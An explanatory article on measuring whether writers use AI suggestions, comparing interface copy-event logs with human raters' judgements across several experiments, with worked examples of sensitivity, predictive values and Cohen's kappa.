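# Measuring whether people use AI-generated text: copy events and human judgement

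## What it means to use AI text, and what an interface can record

People who write with AI often use a program that suggests text for the task at hand, such as a drafted reply or the next few words of a sentence. Researchers who study this kind of writing need to know whether the writer used an AI suggestion. Many check the interface's log, which records when someone copies, pastes or accepts a suggestion. Others have a person compare the suggestion with the final text. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same piece of writing.

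*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. A participant, User 220, had to answer a customer's question about the health benefits of a retiree who takes a job with another company. User 220 first replied without help, writing "I am sorry but I do not have that information". Then an AI suggestion appeared, a yes with a warning that otherwise "benefits will be reduced or eliminated depending on the amount of income you earn". User 220's final answer told the customer to sign up with the new company, warning that "your benefits may be reduced or eliminated depending on your income". The participant never pressed the copy button beside the suggestion, so the log contains no copy event. The suggestion was also wrong, in that the company's reference document did not support it.

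Researchers on overreliance (following AI output that is wrong or unsuitable) need to catch cases like this one, because a study that relied on the log would attribute the mistake to User 220 alone. People who collect training data need to catch them too. The participants in that experiment were writing example conversations for a customer-support model, and a false answer that goes unnoticed becomes training data for the next model. People running other projects want text written without any AI help. In a survey of 155 researchers about gathering free-text answers from online workers, 44% reported seeing workers use language models (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers had used such models to produce 33–46% of the summaries in one task.

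### From the suggestion to the final text

Using AI text starts with exposure, when the suggestion appears on the screen. An interface can log exactly what it displayed and when, but not whether the writer read it. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote about gratitude with AI help. One version of the system displayed a reflective question whenever a participant stopped typing for 20 seconds, and some participants overlooked the questions. A worse problem for measurement is that a writer who reads a suggestion and uses an idea from it in the next paragraph leaves the same record as one who never looked.

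Copying can leave a record, depending on how the page was built. Under *Clipboard API and events* (2026), the World Wide Web Consortium's draft rules for browsers, the browser sends the page a "copy" signal when the user copies something, including by keyboard, and a script on the page can log it. A copy button may instead use a script that writes text straight to the clipboard, and the steps for this in the 2021 draft of *Clipboard API and events* include no copy signal. Logging only the signal can therefore miss copies made with the button, and logging only button clicks misses those made by keyboard.

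The browser sends a separate signal for pasting, before it inserts any text. It sends this signal even when the cursor is somewhere that cannot take text, so a count of paste signals is a count of attempts. The signal is the same whatever the source of the text, so a writer who cuts and pastes their own paragraph also triggers it. The page's script can read the clipboard when the signal arrives, so researchers can save the pasted text and compare it with the suggestion. If the writer pastes into another program, the page receives no signal.

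Some tools insert AI text without using the clipboard. In the co-writing version of Bui and colleagues' system, a suggested continuation appeared after about a second's pause, and pressing Tab inserted it into the draft. A record of this acceptance shows that the inserted words came from the AI, which a paste event alone does not.

Writers often edit AI text after inserting it, which a keystroke log records but a click log does not. The keystroke log behind CoAuthor, a public collection of 1,445 writing sessions with the language model GPT-3, has 13 types of event, including text insertions and deletions, according to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024). In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) replayed the CoAuthor sessions and traced each character to the writer or the AI to work out how much of the AI's text survived to the end. This tracing depends on the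 moment of insertion, so words that a writer reads and then types by hand are logged as the writer's own. User 220's paraphrase would have looked like ordinary typing, and only a comparison of the final version with the suggestion reveals it.

### Four cases

An answer falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the log contains a copy event and whether the final text draws on the suggestion. Ashktorab and colleagues, who had human raters judge use, print an answer to the retirement question for each case.

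| Case | Copy event | Judged use | Answer to the retirement question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied and used | Yes | Yes | The suggestion, word for word |
| Used without copying | No | Yes | "Yes, your new employer's plan will become your primary medical coverage" |
| Copied without use | Yes | No | "No, not quite necessary, if your spouse has a health coverage for you" |
| Neither | No | No | "Your retirement benefits will continue with no change" |

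The answer about the new employer's plan shares little wording with the suggestion beyond its "Yes", so a different rater might have called it independent. The copy log and the rater can each be wrong.

Use without a copy event comes about in several ways:

- The writer retypes the suggestion. In Bui and colleagues' system, Tab means acceptance and typing on means rejection. *CoAuthor* (2022) has a similar rule, under which a writer who continues to type has "dismissed" the suggestions. Someone who types a suggestion out word for word thus goes down as having turned it away.
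- The writer paraphrases, as User 220 did.
- The writer takes an idea, an outline or a tone and leaves the words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, make this their main question: what do suggestions leave behind when nobody copies verbatim?
- The writer copies by keyboard and the log misses it. Ashktorab and colleagues logged only the button. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics*, which documents the statistics for a coding assistant, includes the Copy button in its count of accepted suggestions and leaves out Ctrl+C.
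- The AI text comes from a source that the researchers did not plan for. Woo, Yu and Guo (2025), in *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing*, collected screen recordings from 29 Hong Kong students who were writing with chatbots, and found some of them also inserting predictions from Apple's keyboard and from Google Docs. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) points to tools that call a language model on whatever text the user selects, with no copying or pasting.

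A writer may also copy AI text without using it, for example by copying a suggestion into their notes to compare it with a draft, or pasting it into a search engine to check a claim. Perhaps more often, the writer puts the text into the draft and later removes it. Woo and colleagues counted 266 edits in the 25 recordings that showed any editing of AI text. Of these, 68 were plain insertions, 58 were deletions, and another 44 replaced AI text with the student's own words. These counts do not show how much AI text the students removed, since edits vary in size and one deletion removed only the heading "Introduction".

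Davalos and Zhang measured how much AI text people kept, and the result depended heavily on the kind of work. In CoAuthor's stories and essays, 93% of the characters the AI inserted remained in the final document. In a collection of programming sessions, people discarded 62% of the code completions they had accepted and 81% of the passages they had copied from a chat window. The figures are not strictly comparable, because survival in code was measured by matching runs of 20 characters, which even modest rewriting can break up. Still, a copy event seems to be much weaker evidence of use in programming than an acceptance event is in prose.

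A writer can also copy a suggestion and then submit the opposite answer. The person who wrote "not quite necessary" had pressed the copy button beside a "yes" answer. The log doesn't record whether they edited the pasted text or started afresh. If someone reverses a suggestion by adding only the word "not", nearly all the wording still comes from the AI, so whether that counts as use depends on whether the study is measuring the reuse of wording or of claims.

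### Use, reliance and overreliance

Exposure requires only that the interface showed the writer an AI suggestion. Use requires that wording or ideas from the suggestion appear in the final text. Reliance requires that the writer would have produced something different without the AI. Overreliance also requires that the AI's output was wrong or unsuitable and the writer followed it anyway.

Use and reliance can easily occur without each other. When one of Bui and colleagues' letters opened with "Dear Baba" and a few more words, the system suggested "thank you for always being there for me". A writer who presses Tab has used AI text, but might well have written the same phrase unaided. Conversely, a writer who finds the phrase trite and deliberately writes something else has used none of the AI's words, but the letter would have been different without the AI. User 220's case is unusually clear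 because the earlier answer is on record. The answer changed from "I do not have that information" to a definite instruction, which is about the strongest evidence of reliance a single text can give. Since the suggestion was false, this was also overreliance.

Authors use these words differently. Ashktorab and colleagues classify their raters' yes-or-no judgement of use as "reliance", and Welzel and Vincent use "adoption" for AI output that ends up in the text. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and they treat it as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. People may rely on a model because they trust it or because they are short of time.

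Their paper also explains why older measures of reliance work poorly for writing. Most come from experiments in which an AI recommends an answer, often a yes or a no, and a person makes the final decision. The simplest measure is how often the two agree. Even in these experiments, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, agreement doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who reached the same answer by themselves. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer beforehand and count how often people switch to the AI's. For numerical estimates, they can compute the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Someone who guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5.

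Agreement is hard to define for open-ended text. A writer may keep a suggestion's topic and reject its facts, or keep one sentence in five, and whether that counts as agreement depends on whether the unit is the word, the sentence or the topic. User 220, for example, kept the suggestion's claim but softened "will" to "may". Most writing tasks also have no known right answer, so a researcher cannot readily separate sound agreement from unsound. A long exchange with a chatbot may have no single moment when the writer makes a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who accepts the model's argument for one option and then picks the other. It is unclear whether that user relied on the model, but a yes-or-no measure would have to record one answer.

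### Scoring a log against a judgement

To test how well a copy log indicates use, a researcher needs both the log and a rater's judgement of whether each text was used. The ten texts below are invented. The rater's judgement is the standard here, although raters make mistakes too.

| Text | Copy event | Judged use | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Pasted the suggestion unchanged |
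| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pasted it and fixed the grammar |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Pasted it and kept one sentence |
| 4 | No | Yes | Retyped it |
| 5 | No | Yes | Paraphrased it |
| 6 | Yes | No | Pasted it, then deleted it |
| 7–10 | No | No | Wrote independently |

Sensitivity is the share of real uses that the log detects. The rater found use in five texts and the log detected three of them, so sensitivity is 3/5, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-uses that the log correctly leaves unmarked, here four out of five, or 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of texts with a copy event that contain AI material, here three out of four, or 75%. The negative predictive value is the share of texts without a copy event that contain no AI material, here four out of six, or 67%.

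Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would give. Log and rater agree on seven texts, a proportion of 0.70. But the log has a yes for 40% of the texts and the rater for 50%, so two unrelated sets of labels with those rates would both have a yes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time and both have a no 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

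kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Agreement looks much better if you compare only the totals. The log records four uses and the rater counted five, because the false alarm on text 6 offsets one of the two misses.

Predictive values and kappa also change with how common AI use is, even when the log's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 of 100 texts contain AI material, a log with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity marks 6 of the 10 real uses and 18 of the 90 independent texts. Only 6 of the 24 marked texts, or 25%, are then real uses, and kappa falls to about 0.25. A predictive value from a study in which half the writers used the AI is therefore a poor estimate of the value in a setting where few do.

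Researchers can also choose how sensitive a measure is. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers checked whether members of a control group with no AI assistant had used outside AI. They saved each response every minute. They assumed outside help if a person had left the task page and the text either contained direct evidence of AI use, such as an excerpt from a chatbot conversation, or had grown by more than 75 words between two snapshots. They based this threshold on the people who had the assistant and used it. A quarter of those people never made a larger jump, so the jump test alone would miss about one in four of them. A lower threshold would miss fewer, but it would also catch more people who had dictated their answer or drafted it in another program, which are among the innocent explanations that Davalos and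 Zhang list for a sudden block of text.

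## An experiment that recorded both copy events and human judgement

Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM Research ran an experiment with 34 employees of a large multinational company, including User 220. Each employee answered eight questions about company policy, for a total of 272 answers. For each answer, the researchers recorded whether the person had pressed the copy button beside the AI suggestion, and a rater judged whether the answer drew on that suggestion.

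The experiment was designed to test whether a small obstacle placed in front of an AI suggestion would make people check it more carefully, not to test copy logs. The comparison of copying with judgement appears in one small table late in the paper. The paper gives the four counts and an example of each, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

### Eight questions, four of them with wrong suggestions

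A cheap way to make training conversations is to have a model draft each reply from a reference document and a person correct the draft. In the experiment, participants read a conversation between a "customer" (an employee with a question) and a support agent, then wrote the agent's next reply. They were given a real company document, 555 words long on average, and a suggestion from Flan-T5-XXL, a model Google released in 2022.

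The researchers picked four questions, on a reimbursement form, mental health care, air travel and vacation, for which the model's reply was accurate and complete. For the other four, on working after retirement, the birth of a child, hotels for personal trips and personal leave, the model had made something up. Everyone answered all eight questions in random order, so accurate and wrong suggestions each appeared beside 136 answers. The wrong suggestions always came with the same four questions, so any difference between wrong and accurate suggestions could be partly due to the questions themselves.

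The obstacles were "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a routine decision so that people stop and think. Earlier research had found that people followed bad AI advice less often if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Ashktorab and colleagues gave each participant one of three such steps, and applied it on only some of that person's tasks:

- **Formulate** required people to write and submit their own answer from the document. Only then did the suggestion appear, and they could revise what they had written.
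- **Read First**, as its name suggests, put the document before the suggestion.
- **Highlight** centred on marking the relevant passages of the document.

Wrong suggestions lowered the quality of the answers, and the three steps did not significantly reduce the damage. People in the Formulate group used the AI more on the tasks where the step was missing. The researchers' explanation is that writing an answer from scratch was tiring, so people chose the easier option when they could. "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch", one participant wrote. The finding about the Formulate group depends on how the researchers decided who had used the AI.

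### How the raters decided

The raters marked seven statements about each answer yes or no. Six were about quality, such as whether the answer was accurate or left out key information. The seventh was that the user "appears to have used the AI suggested response" in writing the answer. Using any part of the response, even a phrase or an idea, counted as a yes, so a word-for-word copy and a single borrowed phrase received the same label.

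Four of the authors rated the 272 answers. They had reviewed more than 300 human-resources documents while choosing the tasks, and authors had also written the "gold" answers used as the standard of correctness. The raters split the answers into four batches and marked each statement "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The team settled the "I don't know" cases together, and another author then checked all the ratings for consistency.

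For each answer, a rater saw the reference document, the gold answer, the AI suggestion and the participant's submitted text. The list includes neither the copy log nor the first answers that people wrote under Formulate. Leaving out the copy log is a strength of the design, because if raters had known who pressed the button, some of the agreement between log and judgement would have come from that knowledge.

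The researchers also hid the experimental conditions from the raters. This could conceal whether a participant had gone through one of the three steps, but hardly whether the suggestion was wrong, since the raters had the gold answer next to it and had helped choose the questions. When a rater knows the suggestion is accurate and sees an accurate answer, they may more readily infer that the answer drew on the suggestion.

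Ashktorab and colleagues report no measure of how well raters agreed on the use statement. This is a serious gap because the statement begins with "appears to" and so depends on the rater's judgement. If each batch had one rater, as the division into four suggests, they could not have measured agreement. They do mention resolving disagreements by discussion, so some answers may have had more than one reader, but the final labels would not show how often those readers first disagreed.

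### The four counts

| | Judged used | Judged not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy event | 97 | 10 | 107 |
| No copy event | 45 | 120 | 165 |
| Total | 142 | 130 | 272 |

A researcher with only the log would conclude that people used the AI in 107 of 272 answers, or 39%. The raters found use in 142, or 52%. If the raters are right, the log has these properties:

- Sensitivity is 97/142, or 68%. The log missed 45 uses, nearly one in three.
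- Specificity is 120/130, or 92%.
- The positive predictive value is 97/107, or 91%. Someone who pressed the button usually went on to use the text.
- The negative predictive value is 120/165, or 73%. More than a quarter of the answers without a copy event still drew on the suggestion.

Log and raters agree on 217 answers, a proportion of 0.798. Chance agreement is (0.393 × 0.522) + (0.607 × 0.478) = 0.495, so

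kappa = (0.798 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.60.

That level of agreement is well above chance, but copy events and human judgement are still far from interchangeable. Kappa also doesn't show the imbalance between the two kinds of error, which is the most useful fact in the table. The log has 45 misses and only 10 false alarms, so a count of copy events is 35 answers too low, a quarter of all the uses the raters found.

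The 91% figure also depends on how often people used the suggestions. If they had used one in ten instead of about half, the figure would have been about 50%.

Statisticians who evaluate medical tests would object to the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" here, because they presuppose a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. When the comparison is with something more fallible, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends doing the same arithmetic but calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. It also discourages reporting kappa alone, because overall agreement can look good when one of the two percentages is very low. On this view, 68% of the raters' yes judgements came with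 a click, and that figure is the log's sensitivity only to the extent that the raters were right.

### What the examples show

User 220 has a first answer only because they were in the Formulate group. In the final answer, the suggestion's "you have to" became "you must", and "the amount of income you earn" became "your income". Six consecutive words, "be reduced or eliminated depending on", stayed the same. A rater who had only the suggestion and the final answer could have used those six words to spot the borrowing.

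The final answer doesn't show how the words got there. User 220 may have retyped them or copied them with Ctrl+C. Either would have left the same record, because the log counted only clicks on the button. The same is true of all 45 answers in that cell, so "used but not copied" means "used without pressing the button". Ashktorab and colleagues could narrow this down by checking how many of the 45 contain long word-for-word passages from the suggestion. A participant who kept a whole sentence, punctuation included, probably copied it with Ctrl+C.

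The example printed for this cell, about the new employer's plan, is much less clear than User 220's, because only its "yes" matches the suggestion. Presumably the rater thought that someone relying on the document would not have answered yes, which is reasonable but still only a guess about where the answer came from.

In the copied-but-unused example, where a "yes" became a "no", the rater evidently took "use" to mean keeping the suggestion's claim. The example for the last cell has neither the claim nor the wording, so nobody would dispute its rating.

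All four examples come from the retirement question, where the suggestion was wrong. Borrowing is easiest to recognise in such cases, because a false claim has few other likely sources. In most of the 45 uncopied uses, the suggestion was not wrong.

### Five ways of reusing a wrong suggestion

The raters found use in about 18 of the 136 answers written beside a wrong suggestion (a proportion of 0.133). To see what people had done with the false text, two authors read the answers separately, drew up categories and then met to reconcile them, ending up with five. Their examples come from the question about hotels for personal trips, to which the model had replied "Yes of course you may use [Corporate Credit Card]!", although the document told employees to use a personal card.

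| What the writer did | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied exactly | The suggestion, unchanged |
| Copied with a minor edit | The suggestion, with "that was provided to you" added after the card |
| Copied and removed something | "Yes you may use [Corporate Credit Card]" |
| Copied exactly and added the correct answer | The suggestion, then an instruction to book with a personal credit card |
| Copied and added other material from the document | The suggestion, then a request to review the travel policies |

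"Copied" in these labels means that the wording appeared in the final answer. The two authors assigned the labels from the texts, so a person could fall into any of the five groups without a copy event.

An employee who received the strangest answer, the one with both cards in it, would read that the corporate card was fine and, in the next sentence, that the booking should go on a personal card. Someone who gets a yes-or-no recommendation cannot both accept and reject it. Ashktorab and colleagues treat combining answers in this way as a new form of overreliance and a possible drawback of asking people to write first, since someone who already has a correct answer can add the AI's wrong one to it. They write in their abstract that users "often" did this. But people used wrong suggestions about 18 times in total, and at least one of those uses fell into each of the other four categories, so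 at most about 14 answers were of this kind.

All five kinds get the same "yes" on the use statement. That is enough for finding contaminated training data, because each of the five examples still contains the false permission to use the corporate card, but it doesn't show how much the AI shaped an answer. The categories also leave out people who took an idea without its wording. A rater counted the printed example about the new employer's plan as use, but it fits none of the categories well.

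### When the suggestion is right

When the suggestion was accurate, 0.916 of the answers were judged to have used it, or about 124 out of 136. Adding the 18 answers judged to have used wrong suggestions gives the 142 in the table.

Participants probably distinguished good suggestions from bad ones to a large extent, but the low rate of use for bad suggestions is more trustworthy than the near-total rate for good ones. A wrong suggestion contains a claim that the document does not support, so a participant who repeats the claim very likely took it from the AI. Researchers can therefore use wrong suggestions as tracers. An accurate suggestion matches the document, so a participant who ignores it, reads the document and answers correctly will write something very similar.

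In the vacation task, for example, the customer wanted to know whether a flexible work schedule would affect their vacation eligibility. The gold answer is yes, because employees on such schedules earn vacation according to their weekly hours and years of service. Any good answer has to include much of that, so the raters had to judge mostly from phrasing whether a correct answer came from the suggestion or from the document. The model may itself have taken its phrasing from the document. Ashktorab and colleagues also found that many participants who left an accurate suggestion unused had pasted in passages of the document instead, often at needless length.

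Most of the uses that the copy log appears to have missed involved accurate suggestions. The raters found only about 18 uses of wrong suggestions, so at least 27 of the 45 uncopied uses must have involved accurate ones. The number could be as high as 43, since two of the uncopied uses (User 220's answer and the one about the new employer's plan) involved wrong suggestions.

If all of those 27 to 43 answers resembled the suggestion by coincidence, the number of real uses would fall from 142 to between 99 and 115, and the log's sensitivity would rise from 68% to between 84% and 98%. This is an extreme assumption, because people had the suggestion available and some probably borrowed from it without pressing a button. Still, the published numbers are compatible with a log that misses a third of all uses or one that misses very few. The raters may also have overlooked borrowed ideas among the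 120 answers in the "neither" cell, in which case the log's sensitivity would be lower than 68%.

The experiment's data could support a better estimate. Under Formulate, people submitted an answer before they saw the suggestion. Raters could compare those first answers with the accurate suggestions, without knowing that the writers had not yet seen them, and mark the ones that "appear to have used" the AI. Every marked answer would be a false alarm, so the share marked would show how often raters mistake coincidental similarity for AI use. Ashktorab and colleagues report no such baseline. Welzel and Vincent included one in their own experiment by scoring the writing of people who never saw a suggestion against that suggestion.

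A sound recheck would have to include a sample of the answers on which the log and the raters agree, as well as the 55 on which they disagree. The FDA warns against rechecking only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution, because it assumes that two methods are right whenever they agree. For example, someone might have pressed the copy button, deleted the text and then written a correct answer from the document. If a rater judged that answer to be borrowed, it would be among the 97 even though both measures were wrong.

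### The four types of user

Ashktorab and colleagues also used the judgements to sort people into four groups. Overreliers used wrong suggestions, underreliers left accurate ones unused, appropriate reliers did neither, and a mixed group did both. Average quality scores were 43.33 for appropriate reliers, 42.77 for underreliers and 36 for overreliers.

These types do not fit the other results. The paper describes 19 of the 34 participants as never using accurate suggestions. Each participant saw four, so those 19 people would account for 76 unused accurate suggestions, and the rate of use could be at most 60 out of 136, or 44%. The reported rate is 0.916, which leaves only about 12 unused. Even if an underrelier were anyone who passed over a single accurate suggestion, 19 underreliers would leave at least 19 unused.

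Reversing the labels on the two rates would not resolve the discrepancy. Only about 12 wrong suggestions would then have gone unused, but the 19 underreliers must have left all of theirs unused, which again makes 76, because people who used some wrong suggestions belong to the mixed group. The two rates fit the table of copying and judgement, which totals 142 uses, so the mistake is more likely to be in how people were sorted into types.

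The comparison of quality scores has another problem. The researchers report a test with 3 and 268 degrees of freedom, which fits four groups and 272 independent observations, but the types describe only 34 people, each with one total score. A test on 34 people would have 3 and 30 degrees of freedom and would need a much larger difference to reach the same level of confidence. The overreliers' lower scores are also not very surprising, because the quality statements penalise inaccurate answers and overreliers are by definition people who put inaccurate text in their answers.

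### Limits of the numbers

Repeated answers from the same person also affect the figures for the log. A participant who always copies by keyboard could add up to eight answers to the "used but not copied" cell, so six such people could account for all 45. The paper doesn't break down the results by person, so readers can't tell whether these answers came from many participants or only a few.

The standard formulas for confidence intervals ignore this. Applied to 97 out of 142, they give a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 61% to 76%. A common allowance for clustered data, which goes back to Kish (1965) and which *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* applies to repeat hospital admissions, multiplies the variance by

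1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the average number of observations per person, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's observations are. The 142 judged uses average about 4.2 per participant. No one has published the ICC for copying in this experiment, but if it were 0.3, the variance would nearly double and the interval would widen to about 58% to 79%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from having few people and doesn't account for mistakes by the raters.

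The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them through the company's Slack channels on human-resources topics, and about a quarter worked in human resources. Their confidence in their own accuracy was 5.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with only 4.36 for the AI's accuracy. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so they had good reason to be wary. One complained that the AI was wrong so often that they "needed to read the whole document anyway". People used to a more reliable model may well read less and press the copy button more.

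The suggestions the paper prints are also very short. The one about retirement has 21 words and the one about the hotel has nine, so a participant could retype either in a few seconds. Today's models usually write much longer replies, which few people would retype, so a copy log would probably miss less retyping now. It would still miss a writer who reads a page of AI text and takes one idea from it.

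## Other experiments that logged copying and examined the final text

In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of the uses of AI text that raters found had left no copy event. But the log counted only clicks on one button, and people could retype the short suggestions in seconds. Other experiments gave people different tasks, often with longer AI text, and recorded copy and paste events directly. They help show whether copy events were missing because of how that log worked or because of how people write with AI.

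### Interpreting poems

Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 crowd workers to interpret three poems each. For every poem, participants picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, and explained the effect of each in two or three sentences. A control group of 141 saw no AI text, 115 people saw one interpretation by the language model GPT-4o beneath each poem, and 144 saw three. The researchers had given GPT-4o the same instructions as the participants, so participants could have submitted its text as a complete answer. The two groups shown AI text produced 777 answers, one per person per poem.

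The researchers compared these answers with the AI's text in two ways. For the copy rate, they logged copy and paste events, checked that the copied fragment came from the AI, and worked out what share of the answer's words matched it. For the textual overlap, they ignored the log. They took each sentence of the answer, found the AI sentence that had the most words in common with it, and counted those words. Then

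overlap = shared words, added up over all the answer's sentences / total words in the answer.

They relied mainly on overlap, because "copying behavior can be incidental", and used the copy rate as extra evidence of explicit copying.

One participant, P20, scored high on overlap without copying anything. GPT-4o had written that the phrase "dangerous banks" in Linda Pastan's "Love Poem" stressed the risk at the edge of a creek, a metaphor for the boundaries within a relationship. P20 made the same point in a 37-word sentence that shared 27 words (73%) with the AI's sentence, counting a repeated word only as often as the AI used it. Reading the two sentences together makes the borrowing clear. The overlap score is weaker evidence, because 16 of the 27 shared words are ones like "the", "of" and "which", and any two English sentences about the same poem would share some of those.

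The researchers sorted the answers into three groups: identical to the AI's, more than 57.1% overlap, and less overlap. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Overlap with the AI's text | Copied AI text | Did not copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 99 | 16 | 115 |
| High (above 57.1%) | 90 | 131 | 221 |
| Low (below 57.1%) | 49 | 392 | 441 |
| Total | 238 | 539 | 777 |

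Copying and pasting occurred in 86.1% of the identical answers, but 59.3% of the high-overlap answers and 88.9% of the low-overlap answers involved no copying. If every identical or high-overlap answer counts as use, the log detected 189 of 336 uses (56%), compared with 68% in Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment. The negative predictive value is 73% in both experiments.

The 16 identical answers without a copy event are odd, because the AI's text would take a while to retype. The AI explanation printed in the paper is about 70 words long and covers only one of the three tasks for one poem. A few participants may have typed all of that out, others may have dragged the text across the page, or the log may have failed. As a result, 14% of the answers that were certainly the AI's had no copy event.

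The high-overlap row is harder to interpret, because the 57.1% cutoff has no special meaning. The paper calls it the "medium" rate, but only 43% of the answers lie above it, so it cannot be their median. The paper also doesn't report overlap for the control group's 423 answers, which would show how much similarity comes from reading the same poem and following the same instructions. Stock phrases also increase overlap. For example, P178 copied the AI's opening, "The word/phrase that stuck out to me was", and then discussed a different phrase from the poem.

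The quality scores are another reason for caution about treating high overlap as a sign that people adopted the AI's ideas. Two graders marked each interpretation from 1 to 5, and they had scored the AI's ideas at 4. Among people who saw a single AI interpretation, identical answers averaged 3.56, high-overlap answers 2.38 and low-overlap answers 2.30. If high overlap usually meant that people had adopted the AI's ideas, the difference between high-overlap and low-overlap answers would probably be larger. It was larger among people offered three interpretations, where high-overlap answers averaged 2.40 and low-overlap answers 1.87.

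### What the poetry readers said about their own use

After each poem, participants also reported whether they had used the AI. According to the paper's introduction, 54.8% of the group with one interpretation reported no use, but according to its results section the figure was 45.2%. In that group, 54.5% of inexperienced readers' answers and 36.6% of experienced readers' answers were accompanied by a report of AI use. The overall rate has to lie between those two numbers, so 45.2% must be the share who reported using the AI. On the same reading, the share was 53.0% in the group with three interpretations.

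About 385 answers, half of the total, involved reported use. Copying occurred in 31% of the answers, and 43% were identical or had high overlap. The paper doesn't cross-tabulate these measures, so it's unclear how many answers they have in common.

People who reported no use still wrote better interpretations than the control group. They averaged 2.19 if they had seen one AI interpretation and 1.87 if they had three available, compared with 1.65 for the control group. Zhi and colleagues suggest that readers absorbed a standard from the AI's text without noticing. Participants may also have had a narrow idea of "using" the AI. One described it as useful "to cross-reference my own interpretations", which not everyone would call use. Some may not have wanted to admit using it.

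Another possible explanation is that better readers were more likely to decline the AI. Only the offer of AI text was random, and people decided for themselves whether to use it. This could easily account for the gap in the group with three interpretations. In the group with one, nearly all the better readers would have had to decline, because if scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the best 55% of the control group would also average about 2.2. Experienced readers did decline more often, but in the control group they scored barely higher than inexperienced ones (1.68 against 1.62). Some of the improvement among self-described non-users therefore probably came from the AI.

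### Essays based on the same documents as the chatbot

The mismatch between copying and overlap looks far larger in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). In this experiment, 393 participants played city council members. A company had contaminated the water supply and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Each participant wrote an essay explaining whether to accept, with seven documents to work from, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a union resolution.

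Most participants could also question a GPT-4o chatbot that had all seven documents loaded. The researchers varied when it was available: in the first third of the session, in the last third, throughout, or never. The session lasted either 10 or 30 minutes. Afterwards, participants described how they had approached the task. The researchers sorted these descriptions into types, one of which was importing AI-generated text directly into the essay.

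| Chatbot access | Minutes | Writers | Copied AI text | Some overlap | Described importing AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 10 | 39 | 3 (8%) | 28 (72%) | 8 (21%) |
| Throughout | 10 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 32 (64%) | 13 (26%) |
| Last third | 10 | 50 | 2 (4%) | 35 (70%) | Not reported |
| First third | 30 | 51 | 7 (14%) | 48 (94%) | 12 (24%) |
| Throughout | 30 | 52 | 6 (12%) | 44 (85%) | Not reported |
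| Last third | 30 | 48 | 7 (15%) | 36 (75%) | Not reported |

Across the six groups, the log recorded 28 of 290 people copying AI text, and the final texts of 223 people overlapped with AI text to some extent. These figures do not establish that the log recorded at most 13% of the people who used AI text, because that calculation counts any overlap as use.

The formula is the same as in the poetry experiment, and it gives a score above zero whenever an essay and a chatbot response both contain the word "the". The paper mentions no minimum. Unless the researchers applied one, almost anyone who received a chatbot response would have some overlap, so the column may show little more than how many people asked the chatbot something. In the group with 10 minutes and late access, 30% had no overlap and 38% described making little or no use of the AI, which fits this reading.

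The amount of overlap is more informative than its presence. In essays with any overlap, the average share of matching words ranged from 34% to 51% across groups. But participants had to base their essays only on the seven documents, and the chatbot also answered only from them. A person and a chatbot summarising the same cost estimate will use many of the same names, figures and technical terms, just as two people would.

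In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI access wrote essays whose average similarity to the assigned reading was 0.814. AI access changed that figure by less than 0.001, although AI-generated text was detectable in the essays of students who had access. This is a different similarity measure, so it can't be subtracted from the 34–51%, but the experiment does show that a text can closely resemble its source material with or without AI.

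The documents could therefore account for most of the overlap in the council essays, but their actual share is unknown. Researchers could find out by scoring the essays of the 103 people who never had the chatbot against the responses that other participants received. Any overlap would have to come from the documents, the task and ordinary English. The paper lists these people's overlap as zero only because they had no responses of their own to compare.

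The long chats can also raise the overlap rate, because the formula uses the best match among all the AI sentences a person received, and more sentences mean more chances of a good match. The people with access throughout had the highest overlap rates, about 50%, which may partly reflect how much text they received.

### Better evidence from the same essays

The last column of the table does not use the overlap formula. In the three groups with figures, 33 people described importing AI text, but the log shows only 13 people copying any. Even if all 13 were among the 33, the other 20 described importing text without a logged copy. Some may have retyped it. The category also includes having the AI draft arguments, so others may have restated the AI's arguments in their own words.

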